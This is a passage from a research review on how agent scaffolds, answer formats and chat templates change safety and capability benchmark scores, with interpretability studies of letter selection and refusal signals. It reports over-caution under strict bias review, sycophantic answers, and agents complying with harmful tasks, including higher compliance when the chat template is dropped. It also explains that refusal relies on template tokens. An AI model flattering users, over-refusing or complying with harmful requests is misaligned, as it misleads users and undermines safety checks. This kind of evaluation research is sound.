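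Map-reduce also makes a model write much more before it answers, which could by itself have lowered accuracy. In a chain-of-thought control, the model saw the whole question with its options and reasoned at length in a single call. Across five models, this control changed accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same 200 items. Long reasoning alone therefore does not reproduce the drop.

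A small test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, also suggests that the splitting step contributes to the loss of accuracy. LangChain's version of map-reduce, in which the workers see the original question, lowered DeepSeek's BBQ accuracy by 4 points on 50 items. Gringras's version lowered it by 28 points on the same items.

### What option loss leaves unexplained

In an earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The October 2026 paper is rightly more cautious, and says that its comparisons cannot show how much of the drop comes from format and how much from reasoning.

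The BBQ results are the hardest to explain by the loss of answer options alone. The models pass nearly every BBQ item in free text, so taking the options away from the workers should not have hurt. Under map-reduce, however, DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to ambiguous passages rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. One difference is that the free-text test gave the model the whole passage, while each map-reduce worker saw only a sub-question. Splitting an item can therefore change its content as well as its format, and the final call must then choose a letter based on fragments.

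Some of the loss comes from how the model writes its final answer. On the three benchmarks with lettered answers, the scoring program could not read 0.3% of Opus's answers with direct calls and 5.7% with map-reduce. Excluding those answers reduces Opus's drop from 14.7 points to 10.7.

The sycophancy results are harder to explain. The average score barely changed, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers. Its last column gives the percentage of items where the model's own sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

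| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change | User's views in sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 25.8 |

Gringras suggests that a model that passes the user's views on to its workers gets more agreeable answers back. Final answers were sycophantic for 74.6% of items when the sub-questions mentioned those views and 60.3% when they did not. This is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of five models. DeepSeek also passed on the user's views more often than Opus, yet lost far less. And models may mention a user's views mainly on items where it is hardest to disagree.

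Answers also changed on questions with no safety content. On 500 factual questions about AI systems, map-reduce lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 31% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Instructions to review for bias

The critic never removes the options, so missing options can't explain its 7.6-point loss on BBQ. Gringras tested the effect of the review's wording on 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items. Each review chain made the same four calls, and only the instructions varied, from mild to strict. The instructions told the model to look for bias on BBQ and for common misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table gives the change in points from a direct call.

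| Model | BBQ, mild | BBQ, strict | TruthfulQA, mild | TruthfulQA, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | −4.0 | −0.4 | +4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.0 | −4.3 | +10.3 | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.3 | −12.3 | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −4.4 | +3.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +0.6 | −22.0 | −4.0 | +6.3 |

On BBQ, the mild chain changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points, so the extra calls did not cause the losses under strict review. On TruthfulQA, Llama 4 gained 10 points from the mild chain, which suggests that extra calls alone sometimes affect accuracy.

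The bias review mostly made the models too cautious, although the forum post said that it "makes bias worse". When a BBQ passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% with direct calls to 31.6% under strict review. The critic in the main study had a similar effect, cutting accuracy on those passages from 84.9% to 67.9% while slightly raising accuracy on ambiguous passages. BBQ counts needless caution as an error, but a developer might prefer that error to a prejudiced answer. These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests and all 600 items also appear in the main study.

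### How far the study generalises

The agent scaffolds were simpler than those in real products, which add web search, memory and prompts tuned to a particular model. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search, so its results are a poor guide to how an agent that can browse would perform. A configuration error also capped every call at 1,024 output tokens, half the limit Gringras had planned for the scaffolds.

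The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal of harmless requests, which Gringras calls proxy safety properties. The study did not test deception or help with weapons, so it offers no direct evidence on how agent scaffolds affect either.

Gringras is the sole author and built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the prompts and answer-reading rules may favor Opus. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6 but remains clear, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Excluding Opus can't rule out subtler bias in the software, so the results need an independent replication using software built with another model.

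Other safety research finds that the effect depends on the combination of model and scaffold. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside scaffolds for scientific work. Some scaffolds made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others made little difference or reduced compliance.

An agent scaffold can also determine whether refusal is an available action. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful multi-step tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark when they ran as plain tool-using agents. After the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and a refusal tool, with no further training, the models refused more than 90% of the tasks. GPT-4o's average harm score on the tasks it attempted rose from 0.31 to 0.67, but it attempted far fewer of them. If refused tasks count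 as zero harm, its average over all tasks fell below 0.07. The absence of refusals from the plain agent is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o cannot recognise harmful tasks.

### Agent scaffolds in capability tests

Scaffold effects can be even larger in capability tests, where a model needs tools to do the task. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three agent scaffolds on GAIA, a set of multi-step assistant tasks that require web searches and files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points.

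The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that an API fault interrupted. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap on the harder questions.

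The scaffold can also determine which model looks better. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks involve reproducing a paper's results from its code and data.

| Agent scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) | 94.9% | not tested |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | not tested | 92.3% |
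| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

Opus leads by 49 points in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 leads by one task in OpenCode, although it ran there with a higher reasoning setting than in the other two scaffolds.

These differences do not come mainly from how the agents wrote their answers. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures and attributed only three to rounding or answer format. In CORE-Agent, the usual failure was computing the wrong quantity. In OpenCode, agents more often ran out of time, could not install the required software or gave up. The agents did different work in different scaffolds, whereas much of the map-reduce loss came from withholding part of the question.

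Public leaderboards show a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions made from 2023 to 2025 to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. When the same model appeared in several agent scaffolds, the median gap between its best and worst scores was 15.6 points, wider than the 8.8 points spanned by the top thirty entries. The ranking of two scaffolds reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. But teams chose and tuned their own combinations, so the gaps partly reflect effort and submission date. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same scaffold also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

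Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting that selects the agent scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by up to 27 points. Each score came from only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and the noise from running each task once was about two tasks.

### Confound or property of the product

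Whether a scaffold effect is a confound depends on the claim being made. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A company deciding whether to buy Claude Code with Opus 4.5 should use the second figure, because the scaffold is part of the product. If a researcher compares that figure with another model's score in the standard scaffold, the 9.5-point scaffold effect confounds the comparison.

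*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distinction matters on nine agent benchmarks. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, describes how stable a ranking would be if the test were repeated under similar conditions. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Model rankings from a few scaffolds are limited in the same way as rankings from a single answer format, because the error from the model-by-scaffold interaction shrinks only with more scaffolds. On these benchmarks, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, so testing the same models in more scaffolds would usually be a better use of the money.

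*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that a new scaffold shifts scores but roughly preserves the order of the agents. It argues that this is because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. Rankings could still be unstable among models of similar strength, which are the ones buyers usually compare. Results on CORE-Bench also give reason not to rely on the order being preserved. Hardy and colleagues found that an earlier version had the most consistent model order between scaffolds of all nine benchmarks. On the revised version, GPT-5.4 still fell to 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

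Anyone who sends questions with lettered options through Gringras's map-reduce scaffold will get the lower scores. But people seldom type lettered options into a deployed agent, so the splitting step would usually have none to drop. The more general risk is that this step drops some other part of a request, such as a detail that makes it dangerous. The study did not measure how often that happens. The effect of a strict bias review is more likely to carry over to deployed agents, because the review instructions would be part of the product.

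*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone with API access can put a model into an agent scaffold, and that the model's developer controls few of these scaffolds. Developers therefore cannot test every product in advance. A safety score from one scaffold is adequate evidence about a product that uses that scaffold, but a claim that the model itself is safe has to hold in scaffolds its developer has never seen.

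## How models choose an option and what chat-template tokens carry

Researchers can measure and edit a model's internal states while it answers to tell whether a format changed its choice of option or only the letter it gave for that option. Final answers alone cannot show this. These methods require access to the model's weights, so most of the work covers small open models.

### From a list of options to a letter

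A language model reads an option list in order. At the third option, it can use the question and the first two options but not the fourth, so it can't compare all four until it reaches the end of the list. It must have selected a letter by the decision token, only a few tokens later.

Each attention block contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier position. It then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match best. A head at the decision token can therefore locate one option in the list and copy its letter.

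Most of the evidence favours a choose-then-bind account of how models choose an option. On this account, the model evaluates each option as it reads it, selects a position in the list, such as "the third option", and converts that position into a letter shortly before it answers. If this is right, a format can interfere with the choice, the conversion or both.

### Telling the place from the letter

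Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this account on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 four-option school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They also adapted 100 questions from a set about the colours of objects, replacing each object's name with "this object". The prompt includes the colour, so the model only has to find the right letter.

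They first trained a linear probe on the state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed accurate through the final ones. Without retraining, it also identified the right colour every time in the middle and late layers.

A second probe predicted which of the four options was correct from a single position after the list. At the line break after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer", the probe became accurate in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until the late layers, where it rose sharply.

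This probe could have been detecting either an option's position or its letter, since the two always match in an ordinary list. To tell them apart, the researchers reassigned the letters at random, left the option texts in place and applied the original probe. The question about the capital of France might then look like this.

| Place | Text | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Berlin | A | B |
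| Second | Madrid | B | D |
| Third | Paris | C | A |
| Fourth | London | D | C |

Paris is still the third option, but its letter is now A. If a state encodes the option's position, the old probe will still classify the prompt with questions whose third option was correct, but if the state encodes the letter, the probe will classify the prompt with questions whose answer was A.

At the end of the list, the probe tracked the option's position in the middle layers but failed to track its letter in any layer. Near the answer, it tracked the letter, with accuracy close to the maximum in the late layers, and no longer tracked the position. This is good evidence that position and letter information appear separately, with position first.

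The study is less clear about what the probe predicts, describing the target sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the model's output. On easy questions the two are nearly always the same, so the results don't show what these states contain when the model is wrong.

Reassigning the letters substantially changed the arrangement of Qwen's internal states at the letter tokens, while the arrangement in Llama depended more on the order of the list. Shuffling the letters may therefore disturb Qwen more than Llama, but the researchers did not measure the effect on accuracy.

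### Editing the states

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers run a model on a clean prompt and an altered one, copy part of the internal state from the clean run into the altered run, and check whether the model returns to its clean answer. Wong and colleagues measured the recovery as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{altered}}}$$

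where $\ell$ is the logit of the clean answer's letter in each run. A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the logit.

In one experiment, the researchers edited the states at the line breaks after the options by copying between a run on the original prompt and a run on an altered one. They copied either the whole state or only its component along the direction that the correctness probe had learned. To alter the prompt, they swapped either the letters or the texts of the correct option and another option. They could then match options between the runs by letter or by text.

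| What they copied | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Correctness direction, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Whole state, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

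The first row is the best causal evidence in the study. Suppose the correct answer, "white", is labelled A in the clean prompt and B in the altered one, where "grey" is now A. Matching by letter gives "grey" the correctness value that "white" had in the clean run, and the model moves back towards answering A. Changing one direction in the state is enough to cause this shift, so the model evidently uses the mark.

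The contrast between the first two rows has a simpler explanation than Wong and colleagues' inference that the correctness signal is tied to the letter. "White" is correct in both runs, so copying its correctness value to the same text should give a result near zero wherever the signal is located. The last row is more informative because, with the letters swapped, copying the whole state for the same text fully restored Llama's clean answer. The correctness value was much the same in both runs, so something else in the state must have caused the change, probably the option's own letter.

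A second experiment edited the directions used by the four-way probe. Editing them after the last option had almost no effect, although the probe could identify the winning option there. Editing them at the open bracket just before the answer fully restored the clean answer, but this is not very surprising, because the bracket is the decision token and its state determines the letter.

Only probe results therefore support the claim that the model picks a winner early. The model may not use the signal the probes detect, or it may have a second route to the answer, since later attention can still access the marks beside the individual options. The researchers also warn that an edit restricted to a few directions can miss the ones that matter. They tested only two fairly small models on easy questions in one layout, and the models answered without reasoning first.

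The evidence that the letter arrives late is stronger. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, swapped the letters of two options and then patched the decision token's state one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the patch had almost no effect up to the layer they number 16 and a large effect from layer 17 onward. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly abrupt change.

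### Earlier work on letter-selecting heads

Earlier studies focused on the decision token. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on six MMLU subjects in which it did well. They found that 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's logit.

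Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the decision token to the letter of the right option and copy it into the output. Their queries seemed to encode something like "the Nth item in a list". Another head moved information from the text of the correct option to the decision token, and the correct letter heads used that information to form their queries. This resembles choosing an option first and binding it to a letter afterwards. But the "Nth item" explanation only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

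*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to three open model families and more kinds of question. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching showed that the decision token's state begins to determine the answer at layer 24 of 32, and a single attention head accounted for most of that effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the logit of the chosen letter. The feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all four letters about equally, so they helped the model answer with a letter but not choose which one.

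The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into token probabilities as if the network stopped there. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Both switched abruptly to the right labels several layers later. Olmo did not do this with the labels 1 to 4. A model that switches to the right labels late in the network has fewer layers left to choose the answer, which could explain why some models do worse with unfamiliar labels.

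The patching results for numbered options also fit the idea that the model encodes an option's place separately from its label. Replacing letters with numbers changes the label but not the place, and it moved the critical layer in Olmo from 24 to 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's place and layer 29 its label.

### The right option with the wrong letter

Choosing an answer and binding it to its letter are separate steps, so a model can choose correctly but fail at the binding. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% on MMLU by letter, about chance, but 32% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by answer text. The smaller model's six-point gap is weak evidence because it is small and the two scores come from different scoring methods. Stronger evidence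 is that the smaller model also performed at chance on questions that required no knowledge and only asked for the letter beside a given token.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour task isolates the failure more cleanly. Every model they tested could write the right colour when the prompt stated it, so any error on the lettered version came from the format. The base version of Olmo went from near chance on this task to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, so its earlier letter scores measure almost nothing about its knowledge.

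A model can also bind letters to options correctly but answer wrongly because of a letter preference of the kind that Zheng and colleagues measured. Contributions to a logit add up. Suppose the letter-selecting heads favour C, the correct answer, over A by 0.8, while a general preference for A adds 1.0 to A's logit. The model then answers A. If the heads had favoured C by 3, the model would have answered C despite the preference. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the gaps between letters stayed small in Olmo on the datasets where it did worse, even on questions it got right. Letter preferences should therefore cause the most errors on hard questions, which are the most informative about a strong model.

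*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) proposed a way to recover answers lost at this stage. For a single attention head, it compares the query at the last token with the key at the end of each option and takes the best match as the answer, regardless of which letter has the highest logit. This is useful for diagnosis, but it measures what one part of the network has selected, not the answer a user would see.

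### Chat-specific features on template tokens

All of these experiments end the prompt with a cue for a letter, such as an open bracket. In an ordinary chat, the decision token is instead one of the few chat-template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are nearly the same in every conversation and have little content of their own. Since they come just before every reply, they are a natural place for a model to gather the information that should shape its response.

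Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for what chat training had added to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The feature strengths $f_j$ are shared, but each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

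If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should have a length near zero. The usual measure is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model and one half for a feature of equal strength in both.

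The standard training method can make a concept look chat-only when the base model also contains it, because the method penalises the length of every direction and can shrink the base direction to zero. It produced 3,176 features that looked chat-only, but a check showed that most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations. A second training method, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely avoided the problem.

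With the better method, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Others responded to questions about the model itself, false statements by the user, different kinds of harmful request, and the reply length the user requested. The features for reply length matter for evaluations because an answer rule in a prompt scaffold is also an instruction about the form of the reply.

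To test whether the template tokens affect behaviour, the researchers took the base model's middle-layer states, replaced those at template tokens with the chat model's states, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This hybrid predicted the chat model's next tokens at least as well as a version that added the most chat-specific half of the features at every position. That version had halved the difference between the two models over the first few tokens of a reply. Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour therefore passes through a few template tokens that the user never types.

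Pretraining does little to teach a base model what the template means, so some of the difference at these tokens may arise simply because the base model's states there are unsuited to the chat model's later layers. The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places, and the researchers examined mainly one layer of small models.

### Safety signals at the template

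Refusals usually begin with the first words of a reply, so the template is also a likely place for a model to judge a request. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in a range of aligned models rely heavily on information the model gathers at the template tokens. They regard this reliance as a weakness and report that reducing it is a promising way to strengthen safety mechanisms.

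In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless conversations, using the model's states at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. These probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families and consistently more accurate than probes on the last word the model had written. The researchers used this signal as a safeguard that checks a reply while the model is writing it.

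The same study suggests that the judgement may not be complete before the reply starts. Immediately after the user's request, the states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped considerably. They became easier to separate as the reply grew longer. A test that uses only the start of a reply, or the state just before it, may therefore miss a signal that appears later.

If refusal depends on the template, measured safety should change when an evaluator leaves it out. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared results with and without the template while studying distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark that three small models complied with before any distillation.

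| Model | Chat template | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 33.9 |

All three models looked less safe on both benchmarks when prompted in plain text, without the chat template. Llama looked safer than Qwen with the template and slightly less safe without it. Some of the change could come from scoring, because automatic judges scored the replies and replies to plain text may have a different form. Removing individual parts of the template affected the models differently, so no single token explains the result.

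The measured effect of distillation on safety also depended on whether the test used the chat template. The researchers trained each model on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or in plain text. After plain-text training, Llama's compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 12.2% to 29.8% in tests with the template, which suggests serious damage to safety. In plain-text tests, it fell slightly, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

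Budathoki and colleagues recommend training in plain text and deploying with the template, because plain-text training did less harm in most of their tests with the template. But when Gemma was tested on HarmBench in plain text, compliance was higher after plain-text training (34.8%) than after training with the template (27.6%). The recommendation is reasonable for a company that controls how users reach its model, but anyone can run an open model in either format.

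The researchers also compared the models' *refusal directions*, meaning the difference between the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. The direction's cosine similarity to the original (1 means identical) was at least 0.97 after plain-text training and between 0.53 and 0.75 after chat training. This mostly fits the behavioural results, except for Llama. After plain-text training, Llama's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.97 and its harmful and harmless prompts were as far apart as before, but it complied more than twice as often when the template was used. An intact refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses.

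### What instruction tuning adds

The heads that select letters seem to come from earlier training, although the chat-only features suggest that tuning adds a good deal. Chen and colleagues compared these heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B while studying sycophancy. They took factual questions that the model answered correctly, then added a user's mistaken opinion that changed its answer.

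"Opinion heads" in the earlier layers brought the user's view to the decision token, and "answer retrieval heads" in the later layers then fetched an answer biased by that view. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same when the model answered freely, without options. This is some evidence that lettered questions do not provoke sycophancy through a separate mechanism. It does not explain the sycophancy gap that Gringras found, because Gringras's items asked for opinions, while these questions had right answers.

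The next table compares the ten strongest heads of each kind in the two versions. The effect is the average share of the answer change reversed by patching one head.

| | Shared heads | Effect in base model | Effect in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer retrieval heads | 9 of 10 | about 0.12 | about 0.12 |
| Opinion heads | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning barely changed answer retrieval and amplified the heads that carry an opinion. The first conclusion is well supported for questions that both versions can handle. But they kept only questions on which a model followed every swap of letters and texts, so the comparison cannot show whether tuning helps with questions on which binding used to fail.

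The second conclusion also has a format confound. The opinion was worded the same way for both models, but the tuned model received its prompts in the chat template and the base model received plain text. The doubled effect could come from the training, the template or both. The tuned model could also be run on plain text, which would help separate the two.

The Olmo model that learned the colour task was a base model, which also indicates that binding can develop before instruction tuning. Tuning could still change how often a model answers with a letter at all, which matters when the prompt has no cue such as an open bracket.

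Overall similarity between two versions of a model reveals little about what training changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes further training of an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, on four separate tasks. The activations before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of their length. When the activations were broken into SAE features, similarity in a late layer fell to 0.56 on one task. Some of that drop may reflect a poor fit, because the autoencoder was trained on the original model. The head-by-head comparison in Llama is more informative about answer selection because it measures how much each head changes the answer.

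## What the model's internal state holds when it picks a triage letter

The experiments on letter-selecting heads used short questions with one clear answer. A triage vignette gives a model much more information to weigh before it chooses a letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined the internal states of three open instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

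Each model received the 60 benchmark vignettes, reworded as patients' messages, in two formats with the same clinical text. The free-text prompt ended with the patient's question, while the letter prompt continued with a scaffold of 50 to 60 tokens containing the four urgency levels and an instruction to reply with one letter.

The researchers compared two hypotheses. Under the *representation-shift* hypothesis, the scaffold changes how the model represents the patient's case. Under the *output-mapping* hypothesis, the representation stays much the same, but the scaffold changes how the model turns it into an answer. If the second hypothesis is right, a low letter score is a poor measure of how well the model represents the case.

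### Reassigning the letters

The researchers also ran every vignette with all 23 other ways of assigning the letters A to D to the four recommendations. The table shows accuracy, with free-text answers counted as correct only if both judge models accepted them.

| Model | Letter | Free text | Letter, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 76.3% |
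| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |

The letter format lowered the small Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and raised the large one's by 10. Qwen's difference is not significant with only 60 cases.

The small Gemma got 14 vignettes right only in free text. In 13 of them, it chose B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours (C) when it wrote freely. With reassigned letters, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The patient's message and the four recommendations had not changed, so a poor reading of the case is unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy. This supports the output-mapping hypothesis for the small Gemma without measuring its internal states.

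A fixed preference for one letter does not explain the loss either. A model that always made the same recommendation would keep its original letter in 5 of the 23 reassignments (22%), and the three models kept theirs in 21% to 23% of runs. The reason the standard lettering leads the small Gemma to B remains unknown.

In the other two models, accuracy with reassigned letters was still 5 and 7 points higher than with free text. Something other than the lettering must explain their lower free-text scores. One possibility is the grading, since the judges had to reduce each written reply to a single level.

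### Medical features and urgency on the vignette

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for a representation of the case inside the models. They picked three "medical" features per layer that respond to medical text but rarely to everyday questions about puppies or sourdough. In each model's late layer, these features peaked inside the vignette at least 98% of the time, and their peak activation was almost the same in both formats. Random features of similar strength changed much more between formats.

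Much of this result follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the scaffold leaves the model's reading of the case intact. The scaffold came after the vignette, so it could not change the states at the vignette's tokens, which were identical in the two formats apart from rounding and a small difference in how Qwen's tokeniser splits the last characters. The researchers confirmed this by restricting the comparison to the vignette, where the random features were about as stable as the medical ones. The original contrast therefore shows that medical features respond mainly to medical text and that many other features respond to the scaffold.

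The medical features also do not indicate how urgent a case is, so the researchers trained linear probes to identify the 28 vignettes for which the benchmark accepts D, the emergency room. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the vignette, the probes had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. Again, the position of the scaffold guaranteed that the formats would not differ.

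The probe scores may be too high. Each scenario has two vignettes with the same accepted answers. The researchers tested the probes by leaving out one vignette at a time, so the other stayed in the training data. A probe could succeed by recognising the scenario rather than its urgency. Leaving out both vignettes together would show how much the scores depend on this.

### Urgency at the decision token

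The probes did worse at the decision token, where the three medical features had zero activation in all 60 cases in every model.

| Model | Vignette, letter | Vignette, free text | Decision token, letter | Decision token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The signal's fall from the vignette to the decision token is statistically significant for the larger Gemma and for Qwen. The fall is about as large in free text as in the letter format, so the scaffold does not seem to cause it, and the fall cannot by itself explain why answers differ between the two formats.

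Some of the fall may come from the measurement. On the vignette, the probe used each feature's highest value across all the message's tokens, but at the decision token it used the values from that token alone. It also used SAE features rather than the full state. The SAE for Qwen keeps only 100 features per token and reconstructs the state with an error of about 34%, compared with 14% for Gemma, so it may have discarded the urgency signal.

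Qwen's answers suggest that the probe missed information about the patient. The probe scored no better than chance at the decision token, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter for 75% of the vignettes. That accuracy alone is weak evidence, because always answering C would score 63% on this benchmark. But Qwen also chose the right letter for five of the eight patients who could stay at home, so information about the patient must have reached the answer. That information could have been in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or it could have reached the answer through attention in the layers after the one measured.

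The small Gemma has the highest probe score of the three models at the decision token, but it chose the emergency room in only 2 of 1,380 runs with reassigned letters. It also missed all four vignettes for which D is the only accepted answer, in both formats. The signal the probe detects evidently has little influence on whether this model recommends emergency care.

The study also leaves some doubt about which token it measured. It defines the decision token as the last token of the user's message, such as the full stop at the end of the scaffold, but another passage places it in the chat template. Several template tokens follow that full stop, and the letter depends directly on the state at the last of them. If some measurements used the full stop, the model could still have gathered information about the patient at those later tokens before it answered.

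### Descriptions of the state in plain English

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a model's internal state into readable text, without a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

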